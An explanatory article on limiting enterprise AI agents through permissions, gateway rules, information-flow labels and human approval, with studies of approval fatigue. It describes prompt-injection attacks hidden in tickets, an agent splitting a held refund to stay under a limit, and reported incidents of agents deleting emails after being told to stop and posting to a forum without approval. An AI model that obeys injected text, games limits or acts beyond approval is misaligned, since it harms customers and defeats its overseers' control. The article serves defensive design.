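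Some of these settings are easy to misread. An explicitly empty list of allowed Google drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the lists for Microsoft Teams removes their restrictions. The option "Disable new actions" affects only actions that appear later and leaves existing ones on. An administrator's rules on when ChatGPT must ask for permission apply to ordinary conversations, while each workspace agent follows the approval settings its builder chose. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted item and one restricted item after every change, which takes a few minutes and shows what is allowed more reliably than the settings page.

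### When every check passes and payroll still leaks

Because these limits only restrict which data the agent can access, it can still disclose information to a reader who shouldn't see it, even when every setting works as designed.

Suppose the reporting agent posts its Friday summary to a Slack channel with 40 members, six of whom are entitled to see payroll. The builder connected the agent to the finance database through a service account that can read payroll, because the accountants had set it up for the month-end close. When costs in the northern region are unusually high one week, the agent finds the reason in the payroll table. It writes that costs rose because the new regional manager joined on 5,200 euros a month, which reveals the manager's salary to the 34 members who aren't entitled to see it.

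| Condition for the agent's work | Met? |
|---|---|
| The service account has permission to read payroll | Yes |
| The token's scopes cover reading the finance database | Yes |
| The administrator has enabled the database app and its read actions | Yes |
| The builder has given the agent access to the app | Yes |
| The agent has permission to post in the channel | Yes |
| Every member of the channel is entitled to read payroll | No, but no system checks this |

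Posting the summary was part of the agent's job. Reading payroll wasn't, but nobody had removed its permission to read it. The post is safe only if every member of the Slack channel may read every source that contributed to it. Neither system can check this alone, because the database doesn't record who belongs to the channel and Slack doesn't record where the sentence came from. A proper check requires software that tracks confidential data from its source into outgoing messages.

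The example is close to how OpenAI's product works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* describes agents that run on a schedule and send their results to a channel. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, agents in Slack generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections because Slack can't pause a run for each user to sign in. By June, OpenAI required shared connections for every app an agent uses in Slack. The later version of the help page keeps this requirement. It recommends limiting the connection to what the agent needs and, if builders use a personal account, keeping the agent in a trusted channel of company employees.

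OpenAI now also offers a separate assistant that can ask to use a user's own app connections for some tasks, as *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* describes. The assistant runs through a service account, and the user's Slack or Teams account shows who made the request. It doesn't automatically inherit that user's access to files or private channels. In Slack, the user may be able to let the assistant use their apps for a week at a time. Other people can't use those apps by asking the assistant.

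That stops Maria from seeing too much through a shared account, but it doesn't solve the payroll problem. If the finance director asks about northern costs in the channel and approves the use of their own connection, the assistant is fully authorized to read payroll and can reply in front of all 40 members. OpenAI tells users to consider who can read a conversation before they authorize such a request, but a director who expects a sales figure has little reason to think of payroll. It is safer to ask the question in a private conversation with the assistant.

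Memory can carry information to the wrong readers in the same way. OpenAI's workspace agents keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and each channel in Slack, and don't combine them. A remark in the director's private session therefore shouldn't resurface in the channel. But later runs in a channel can use what the agent remembers from it, even when a new member starts them.

The best fix is to remove payroll from the service account's permissions, since the agent doesn't need it for its job. A rule against searching for the word "salary" would be a poor substitute. OpenAI explains that its constraints limit the requests an agent can send to an app but don't filter what the app returns, so a request about northern costs could still return the salary table.

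If the summary has to include personnel costs, the database administrator can create a separate table with totals for each region and give the agent access only to that table. Each total has to cover enough people to hide one new employee's pay. The company could also restrict the channel to people who may see payroll. It would then have to check every new member, and the sales staff who were supposed to read the report would lose access to it.

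### Permissions for individual resources

An administrator can easily remove an account's access to payroll when the source system controls access table by table, but many apps allow an account to read either everything or nothing. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a prototype from the University of Washington that adds finer limits between the agent and the app. It works for agents that call software interfaces (APIs) and for agents that operate web pages in a browser.

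The developer arranges the app's data as a tree. A calendar, for instance, has years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create, so a user can let the agent read June 2026 appointments without letting it add any. Permission for a month covers all its days. A finance system could have separate branches for sales and payroll, and the reporting agent would get read permission only for sales.

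When the agent makes an API call, AC4A intercepts it. A function written by the app's developer works out from the call and its parameters which permissions are sufficient. The framework then subtracts the permissions the user has granted, separately for each kind of action:

remaining = needed − granted

AC4A allows a call only if the agent has every permission the call needs. If the agent asks to read June and July but has permission only for June, AC4A blocks the whole call. The user can see which permission was missing and decide whether to grant it.

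For a browser agent, a configuration file links parts of the page to places in the tree. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every part the agent has no permission for. The same permission for June therefore works in the calendar's API and on its website, and the developer doesn't have to write a rule for each tool.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated the prototype in two case studies. In the first, a game of tic-tac-toe, the agent needed read permission to see the history of earlier games and write permission to delete it. In the second, the agent's task was to book a flight using an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the calendar for June didn't let the agent read July or create an event in June. The agent could search for flights, but it couldn't book one until the user allowed it to book that specific flight, and it needed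 another permission to read the credit card.

The researchers deliberately triggered the requests that AC4A should block, and some of the prototype's API services can run on simulated responses. They don't report how often AC4A blocks the requests it should, how often it blocks legitimate ones, or any trial in a company. The case studies show that the mechanism can work on real web pages, but not how often a developer would describe an app's data wrongly.

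AC4A relies on those descriptions being accurate. If a function declares that a call reads only January's data when it also returns half of February's, the framework lets the extra data through. Parts of a web page that the configuration file doesn't mention stay visible by default, so a redesign of a payroll page could expose salaries until someone updates the file. Sharma and Grossman think the framework's most significant practical limitation is the work of writing and maintaining these descriptions.

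AC4A also has no direct way to express a condition such as "purchases under 200 dollars", and the customer agent would need a similar condition for refunds. Permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets the agent change one appointment on a certain day, the agent can later use the same permission to delete a different appointment on that day.

### How much excess access agents have

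Published studies show that excess access is a recurring problem, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many business agents have too much. Among the studies that Surapani and colleagues review, one found that tools with too many privileges were a common risk in agents' software. Another found that programs offering tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard, often have broad access to the computer they run on. A third counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a growing share of them take actions. All three examine software that developers have published, not the permissions that companies grant to agents that write reports or contact customers.

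Surveys of security staff address the question more directly, but they record what respondents believe about their agents' access, and the sponsor is often a company that sells software for managing that access. A high figure may reflect respondents' worry or their lack of an inventory to consult.

A company can measure its own case more directly by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it uses. If the reporting agent's account can read 48 tables but the agent queries only seven in three months, the other 41 are candidates for removal. The agent's owner should first check whether any of them are needed for a yearly report. The owner should also review the seven, because the agent may be using tables it shouldn't be able to read. Payroll, for example, would count as in use after the Friday when the agent explained northern costs.

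## Checking each action against written rules

Action rules can prevent some of the mistakes that restricting the customer agent's account won't stop, such as paying the wrong amount or writing to the wrong person. An action rule is a written condition that a tool call must meet, such as a 50-dollar limit on refunds. Software enforces the rule before the call reaches the payment system.

### How the check works

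Each of the agent's tool calls first goes to a gateway, a program between the model and the company's systems. The gateway reads the tool's name and parameters, finds the rules for that tool and looks up any other facts the rules require, such as the address on a ticket. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person decides. If it blocks the call, it returns a text refusal to the model, which can then try something else.

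Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket causes the model to request a $900 refund. The gateway compares the amount with the $50 limit and doesn't pay. The instruction's wording has no effect on the comparison.

A developer could instead write "never refund more than 50 dollars" in the agent's prompt. The model would usually obey, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is not reliable enough for security. Even a model trained never to do something follows that training only with a certain probability, which depends on what it reads. The paper gives the example of a check that correctly refuses 99 percent of unauthorized requests and leaves 1 percent for attackers to exploit. If each malicious ticket had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who sent 100 of them would have about a 63 percent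 chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can improve their odds by searching for wording that works.

The sentence still belongs in the prompt because it keeps the agent from requesting refunds that the gateway will block, but it can't be the only safeguard.

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. If the developer also gives the agent a browser logged in to the payment system, the agent can issue a refund by clicking a button, and the rule for the refund tool never applies. A rule about clicks would be hard to write because a click's position on the screen doesn't show what the click does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system called ceLLMate that checks the web requests the clicks produce, where a purchase or refund is easier to recognize.

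### Rules in two products

OpenAI offers rules of this kind at two levels. Administrators set parameter constraints for the whole workspace, and builders set action constraints for a single agent. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* gives the example of an email tool whose `to` field accepts only addresses in an approved domain. Other constraints can limit file sharing to the company's own domain or email searches to messages from approved senders. The model receives the limits in advance, so ChatGPT can explain why a request isn't allowed and help the user rephrase it.

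A rule that allows email only to an approved domain would suit the reporting agent if it emailed its summary to colleagues. It would not work for the customer agent, whose customers use many different email providers. That agent needs a rule that checks the recipient against the ticket. OpenAI's published examples instead compare a parameter with a fixed domain, document or pattern, and none of them keeps a running total.

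Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a more general system in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each request and checks it against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). A rule permits or forbids a tool call depending on who makes it, which tool it uses and its parameters.

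The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, so if the company forgets to write a rule for a new tool, the agent can't use it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. AWS also provides a log-only mode, which records what the system would have decided without blocking anything. A company can run a new rule in this mode for a week and count the harmless calls it would have stopped.

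Cedar evaluates each request separately. In August 2026, AWS released an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can also refer to the agent's earlier actions. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour in the same session. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it has invented. The same pattern could limit replies to addresses the agent has found in a ticket. But an agent that had opened two tickets in one session could then send either customer the other's reply, so the rule would also have to match the ticket number.

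### Three rules for the customer agent

Suppose the customer agent works for a company that pays refunds in dollars. It should reply only to the address on the ticket, attach no internal file and refund at most 50 dollars without approval. In plain pseudocode, the rules look like this:

```
send_reply(ticket, to, text, files):
    allow if  ticket is the one assigned to this run
         and  to = the sender's address stored with that ticket
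         and  every file comes from the public documents folder
    otherwise block

issue_refund(ticket, order, amount):
    block if  ticket is not the one assigned to this run
          or  order does not belong to the customer on the ticket
          or  amount <= 0
    hold  if  amount > 50
    otherwise allow

any other write action:
    block
```

The gateway gets the sender's address from the ticket system. If it relied on an address the model had copied from the complaint, a line such as "please answer me at my new address" could redirect the reply. The program that starts the run should also assign the ticket number, because an agent that supplied its own could name another customer's ticket, and every comparison would then succeed for the wrong person.

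These rules will also block some legitimate requests. For example, a customer who writes from a work address can't have the answer sent to a personal one. Instead of blocking such replies, the company can hold them for an employee to review, which takes a minute each time.

The second rule prevents a refund to another customer with the same surname, but it doesn't prevent a refund to the right customer for the wrong order, or a refund of $45 when $4.50 was due.

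### Two hundred refunds of 49 dollars

Each refund of 49 dollars passes the check, so two hundred of them can cost 9,800 dollars without breaking a rule. Fraud is one possible cause, but the agent could also get around the limit without an attacker. If the gateway holds a refund of 98 dollars, an agent trying to finish the ticket may split it into two refunds of 49 dollars.

As rules, the running totals suggested earlier look like this:

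```
hold if  refunds to this customer in the past 30 days + amount > 50
hold if  refunds to all customers today + amount > 2,000
```

The first line stops the split refund. With the second, the gateway would hold the 41st refund of 49 dollars on any day, after the company had paid 1,960 dollars. But the agent normally issues about 40 refunds a day, so a daily total that leaves room for normal business would also allow 200 bad refunds spread over five days and many customers.

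Dogwood can express rules about running totals. In an AWS example, a rule blocks any transfer that would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more, so two transfers of 1,000 pass and the third fails. However, the total covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the total by starting a new session. If the company starts a new session for every ticket, the total starts from zero for each of 200 refunds, and all of them pass.

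AWS's *Temporal policies* also caps each condition's window at 24 hours, which rules out the 30-day limit. Adding or changing such a rule ends the sessions in progress, and new ones start with an empty history. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced separate rate limiting for the gateway along with Dogwood. Rate limits usually count requests, so a company would still have to add up the money elsewhere. The payment system is a better place for the total because it records every refund, whichever session, agent or employee issued it.

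A rule that limits a total can fail when several calls arrive together, even if it adds correctly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment, under a cap of 5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead, blocks the third transfer.

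The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) recommends reserving part of the limit before each action. The system must check the remaining amount and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both claim the last 49 dollars. If the payment system then doesn't respond, the refund may or may not have gone through. Releasing the reservation could allow the company to pay twice, while keeping it indefinitely could block legitimate refunds.

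Payment software usually recognizes duplicate requests by giving each request an identifier that stays the same when the sender tries again. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the request exactly. After a timeout, it might split a refund in two or use another tool, and the new requests would not have the original identifier. A check that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid would limit the loss.

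Rules about history are also harder to check for mistakes. Software can analyse ordinary Cedar rules mathematically and find, for example, a condition that no request could ever meet. InfoQ reports that this analysis doesn't work for conditions about past events. The company has to test its running totals case by case, although they are among its most complicated rules.

### Labels that follow the data

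The attachment rule keeps the agent from sending an internal file, but the agent can still copy a paragraph from it into a reply. To prevent that, software has to track where the text came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling data when the agent reads it and passing the label on to everything made from that data. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how trustworthy its source is.

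This is the check that was missing when the reporting agent revealed a manager's salary to a Slack channel. The software would work out the summary's label from its sources:

permitted readers of the summary = permitted readers of sales ∩ permitted readers of payroll

Most of the channel's members may not read payroll, so the software blocks the post, whatever words the summary uses.

Software can easily follow a number through a spreadsheet, but not through a language model. If a model reads a payroll table and another table and then writes a paragraph, nobody can tell from outside which sentences used the payroll data, so it is safest to assume they all did. The agent's text would then carry the restrictions on every file it had read, and an agent that reads many files would soon be unable to send anything to anyone. Newer designs avoid this by controlling what the planning model can read.

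CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading. One model receives the trusted instruction, such as "answer ticket 4417", and writes a short program before anyone opens the ticket:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4417)
order  = find_order(ticket.customer)
answer = draft_reply(ticket.text, order)
send_reply(to = ticket.sender, text = answer)
```

A second model, which can't call tools, reads the complaint and drafts the answer. A hidden instruction in the complaint may influence the draft's wording, but it can't add a step that changes the delivery address, because the program is already complete. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If `find_order` returns someone else's order, the answer inherits that customer's label, and a rule can stop the software from sending the answer to the person who wrote the ticket.

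Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues tested CaMeL, which they designed, on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, messaging, banking and travel systems. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, and it scores completed tasks separately from successful attacks. In the 2025 version of their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

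The guarantee is that hidden instructions can't add steps to the plan or send data where a rule forbids it, provided that the rules and labels are correct. AgentDojo's email and banking tasks resemble office work more closely than programming does. The loss could be greater for a customer agent, though, because the planning model has to provide for every kind of request a ticket might contain without reading the ticket.

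FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps the agent's usual loop and tracks both kinds of label through it. Trusted code around each tool labels its results, and the main model can inspect restricted data selectively. Allowing only a short answer, such as yes or no, reduces the risk of such inspection. Zhou and Zhang show why this isn't always enough. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, a "yes" from the wrong source can release confidential data. The system therefore has to check whether the source is entitled to give that answer, as well as the answer's form.

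Companies will also need exceptions, since a permanent label would keep payroll totals out of the annual accounts. Someone has to decide when the software may remove a label, for instance after it has added up the pay of at least 20 people, and each exception is another rule that could be wrong.

### Who writes the rules

The person who knows the refund policy and the programmer who can write Cedar are often different people, so both products let people describe a rule in ordinary language. In OpenAI's agent builder, the person building the agent describes the restriction, then reviews the rule the software generates before adding it to the agent. AWS translates English descriptions into Cedar. It then checks that the rule refers to tools and parameters that exist, and looks for rules that permit too much, block too much or contain conditions that no request can satisfy.

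These checks can find a faulty rule, but they can't show whether a sound rule is the one the company wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a small example in which the stated limit is "$500 or less" but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake only blocks a legitimate refund. The opposite mistake would pay out refunds the company meant to refuse, and that rule would also be valid Cedar.

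AWS advises users to review generated rules and test them in log-only mode, and says complex cases may need refinement. Neither OpenAI's help page nor AWS's overview gives a figure for how often a generated rule matches what the user meant.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2026), which presents a rule language for agents, tested safety rules that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, generated for simulated household robots. About 96 percent of the actions that the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71 percent of the hazardous actions. These numbers don't carry over to business agents, because current models are much stronger and a refund limit is simpler than household safety. The missed hazards are still a useful warning, because a missing rule is easier to overlook than one that blocks too much. It doesn't stop anyone's work, so nobody complains until something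 goes wrong.

It helps to test each rule with cases on both sides of its limit. For a refund limit of 50 dollars, these would include refunds of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 dollars, a negative amount, another customer's order and two requests at once. The person who sets the refund policy can check the expected results without reading code.

Fixed rules suit the customer agent because it does the same job every day. They are harder to write for an agent that takes on whatever an employee asks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a software developer who asks an agent to comment on one item in a project tracker. The agent needs permission only to open that item and write in its comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions. By then it has read text from strangers, which could influence a model writing the new rules.

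One answer is to let software tighten the rules by itself but require approval to loosen them. Progent, a research system that checks tool calls and their parameters, works this way. The approval step preserves the limits a company already has, but it doesn't protect the company if the first version of the rules was too generous.

### Limits that get lost on the way

A correct rule can still fail if the system that carries out the action never receives it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a certain summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the agent's credential has only a general scope for sending mail, so the mail service would deliver the message to Bob just as readily. The survey states the condition that the company should be able to show:

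actions the controls allow in practice ⊆ actions the policy permits

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the controls allow less than the policy does, the company loses some useful work. If they allow more, the agent can take actions that the policy doesn't allow, and checking its credential won't reveal this. Software can verify the condition only when the policy and the effects of each tool are written in a suitably restricted language and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

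Few tools come with such a description. A translation tool might start sending its text to an outside service after an update, while its name and parameters stay the same. Calls to the tool would still pass its rule, although each one now discloses the text to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose that developers write down which data a tool reads, where it sends that data and what it changes, and compare these descriptions after each update. For outside services whose code nobody can inspect, they suggest trial runs and monitoring outgoing data.

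A similar gap arises when an approved reply waits in a queue overnight. By morning the customer may have changed her address, or a manager may have withdrawn permission. The gateway should check again just before sending, because nobody can recall the message afterwards. The survey compares designs and proposes research, so it doesn't show which of these problems occurs most often.

### Which errors a rule can catch

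Rules work best against scope errors. They also catch a target error when another record contains the right answer, such as the address on the ticket, but if the right answer exists only in the customer's words, the rule has nothing to check the action against. Rules can catch disclosure errors too, but only for data that somebody has labelled.

| Kind of error | A rule can stop this | This would still pass |
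|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The reporting agent calls a tool that edits a finance table | A permitted tool starts forwarding data after an update |
| Target error | The customer agent replies to an address that isn't on the ticket | It refunds the wrong one of two orders by the same customer |
| Content error | The growth figure in a report's data field differs from the one software calculates | A reply gives the customer "two months" to return a product when the policy allows 30 days |
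| Disclosure error | A summary based on payroll goes to people who may not read payroll | Readers work out a salary from two totals they may both see |

Content errors are the hardest to define in written rules because a rule needs a definite value to compare. The company can require the agent to enter figures in separate fields, and software can then recalculate them from the tables. In free text, a rule that searches for "60 days" misses "two months", and a rule that lists both misses "until the end of the summer". Finding wrong statements in an otherwise permitted message therefore requires a check of the text's meaning.

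## Asking a person to approve an action

In an approval step, an employee reads the agent's reply before it goes to the customer. The employee can see that a promise to accept returns "until the end of the summer" contradicts a 30-day policy, even though no written rule mentions summer.

### How the agent waits

Suppose the customer agent is about to refund 120 euros. The model writes the tool call as usual, and the permission layer detects that it needs approval. The permission layer stores the call with all its parameters, pauses the run and sends a request to a reviewer. If the reviewer accepts, the permission layer carries out the stored call and returns the result to the model. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives a refusal as text, or the run ends.

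The request usually appears where the reviewer already works. For example, eesel's *Actions and approvals*, the documentation for a customer support agent, shows a card in a Slack thread that lists the connected system, the action, the ticket and the content. Employees can forward the link to a colleague, but only someone signed in as a workspace editor can decide whether to approve the action.

The company also has to choose who approves the agent's actions. Creatio, which sells software for managing customer relations, offers two arrangements. Under what Creatio calls self-confirmation, the person using the agent answers the request, while delegated approval sends it to another reviewer. Self-confirmation gives users a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood them, but the company needs a second person, as in a bank's maker-checker process, to stop an employee who asks the agent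 to refund a friend.

Telling the model to ask first does not replace any of this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going after she told it to stop.

A similar failure at Meta had wider consequences. In March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question from an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, the agent should have shown the reply only to the employee who requested it.

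A second employee followed the incorrect advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorization could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and denied that anyone had mishandled user data. According to Futurism, the spokesperson also stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes.

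An enforced approval step would have held the post until the engineer had read it. That would have prevented the exposure if the engineer had noticed the mistake or kept the answer private. If the engineer had skimmed the answer and clicked "approve", the incident would still have happened.

### What products do by default

OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before every write action unless the builder changes the setting. For some apps, the builder can choose "Never ask" or set approval separately for particular write actions. OpenAI advises care with these settings for agents that can send, edit, post or delete content. The default stops protecting the company if the builder tires of the interruptions and turns approval off.

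In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent's tool calls need a person's approval only if the builder turns that setting on. *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry dated 1 September, describes a separate switch for each tool in each agent, due for general release that month. Microsoft suggests using it for actions such as sending emails, closing tickets and processing payments. The request appears in the channel where the agent works, such as Microsoft Teams, and the person can approve the call, deny it or give approval for the session.

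Approving for a whole session is convenient, but if the approval covers a tool with any parameters, an employee who accepts one reply also accepts every later reply in that session, to any customer. Microsoft is stricter with plugins for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product. It normally offers an "always allow" option only for requests that read data, and users have to confirm each request that creates, changes or deletes something.

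Some products let the reviewer change an action as well as accept or refuse it. Glean's *Human in the loop experience for actions* explains that a user can edit the fields of a customer record or the text of a comment before the agent saves it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a simple confirmation and a mode called return of control, in which a person can change the parameters or add context, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Editing suits customer replies because a reviewer can correct one wrong date in a good reply, whereas refusing it would make the agent start again.

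Copilot Studio also has a preview feature for approvals in several stages. Microsoft's *Build advanced approvals in agent flows* describes it as a way to coordinate decisions across departments. The month-end agent could use it for large journal entries that both an accountant and the finance director must approve.

### When nobody is there to answer

An approval step needs someone to be available, but the reporting agent may run at six on a Friday morning. Products handle this differently. According to NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)*, a scheduled run pauses when it reaches a protected tool and shows the status "Awaiting approval". In Creatio, if nobody responds within a time limit, the agent continues without carrying out the action, according to *Set up tool confirmation*. OpenAI's help page covers both schedules and approvals but doesn't explain what happens when a scheduled run reaches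 an action set to "Always ask". A company that uses both should test the combination with a harmless post before relying on it.

When nobody answers an approval request, pausing the task or letting the request time out is safer than treating silence as consent. Pausing preserves the work, but it can go out of date. If a manager approves Friday's summary on Monday, it may contain figures that the accountants have since corrected, so the agent should read the tables again and submit a new version. A time-out avoids sending anything out of date, but it can leave a meeting without its report or a customer waiting over the weekend.

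When an agent is stuck waiting for approval, somebody may remove the approval step to get it moving. In *Copilot Studio Autonomous Agents*, Reshmee describes an unattended agent that got stuck on "Waiting for user" when it tried to create a record, and again when it tried to reply to an email. It was waiting for missing information rather than approval. The fix was to let the model write the missing text, after which the agent created the record and sent the reply with nobody involved. For an agent stuck on an approval, the equivalent fix is "Never ask", which removes the approval step. It would be better to schedule the run for when the reviewer is at work, or to let the agent save a draft overnight.

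### Do people catch the bad action?

Anthropic tested this with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the results.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

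Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, although the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this still lets 11 percent through.

With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6 percent figure by only about two points either way. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who always click fastest. Anthropic doesn't report the group sizes or how it chose when the command appeared.

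The result is also hard to apply to an office. The testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. An employee whose name goes on a refund has more reason to check it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The material differs too. Reading a shell command takes technical knowledge, while any support clerk can see that a refund is going to the wrong surname. But the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and a polite reply with the wrong return deadline looks harmless. A support clerk could therefore do better or worse than 13.6 percent, depending on the error.

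Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with its automated reviewer as the default on several plans, and it reports that teams using the reviewer complete about 25 percent more code changes. The numbers may still be right, but an independent group should repeat the test before a company treats 13.6 percent as typical.

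In Anthropic's usage data from real work, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, because if only 2 percent of the commands deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. Some of those users surely wanted different work done and saw no danger in the plan. Still, people who approve nearly every command are evidently willing to object when asked about what the agent will do and why.

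A company could ask a reviewer to approve a batch of actions in one request. Suppose a courier loses a van's load and the customer agent proposes to pay 12 customers 15 euros each. The reviewer is more likely to consider the payments carefully if one request lists the names, orders and amounts than if each payment has its own prompt. An action rule can then restrict the agent to the 12 payments on the approved list.

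### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for the problem that Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue. This fatigue can lead people to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

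*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information; some reports involved both problems. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. An office equivalent would be a request to "process the March refund list" that doesn't show the list. The study covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often careless approval leads to damage.

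Some people also notice that they check requests less carefully over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful. One interviewee explained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

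These volunteers were describing their own habits, so they are probably less careful than they say. But about 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a reason not to mix such requests in with many harmless ones.

### Reviewers outside software

Yan's study is closer to office work because it excluded people from the software industry and used everyday tasks. The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

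One group of 34 people decided on every action. They stopped 59.6 percent of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

Several things could explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. There were only 18 prompts, too few to tire anyone. And more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants were often reminded that the assistant overstepped, unlike a support clerk who approves 100 good replies in a row.

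Many of the approvals are also excusable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce the trip publicly. The more worrying approvals came from the 12 who let it read private messages and the 12 who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The study was a simulation with no real accounts, so the participants, like Anthropic's testers, risked nothing.

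A model had already allowed eight of the 18 actions, so a second group saw only the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. These participants stopped 53.9 percent of the excessive actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18. Cutting the number of prompts apparently didn't make people more careful in such a short session. It might help in a working day with hundreds of prompts, but Yan's study can't show that.

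A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that came up for a decision. After adjustment for differences between the actions, this group's overall rate of stopping excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action. A manager who answers "ask me" to every question about what an agent may do is likewise postponing the decision until a time when it will get less thought.

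Yan also found no reliable difference in how much control the three groups felt they had. Staff who say their agent is under control may sincerely believe it, but a company needs other evidence.

None of these studies had employees approve financial reports or replies to real customers. Reports could well be harder to judge. A reader can judge a request to post publicly from the request itself, but someone who reads in a summary that sales grew 8 percent has to open the sales tables to find out that they grew 5 percent.

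### What a reviewer needs to see

A useful request puts the action and the evidence for judging it on one screen. For the reply about summer returns, it could look like this:

```
Reply waiting for approval
To            Anna Keller, at the address stored with ticket 4417
Attachment    returns policy, from the public documents folder
Text          "You can return the lamp until the end of the summer."
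Held because  the reply mentions a return deadline
On file       delivered 2 June; policy allows 30 days
```

The reviewer can see within seconds that the deadline is wrong. Without the last line, they would have to look up the order, which a busy reviewer may not do.

Current products don't always show this much. In Glean, the approval request doesn't show a preview for actions that create emails, documents or spreadsheets in Google's and Microsoft's products. The person clicks "Allow" and edits the result afterwards. Editing afterwards works for a draft, but not for a message that has already been sent.

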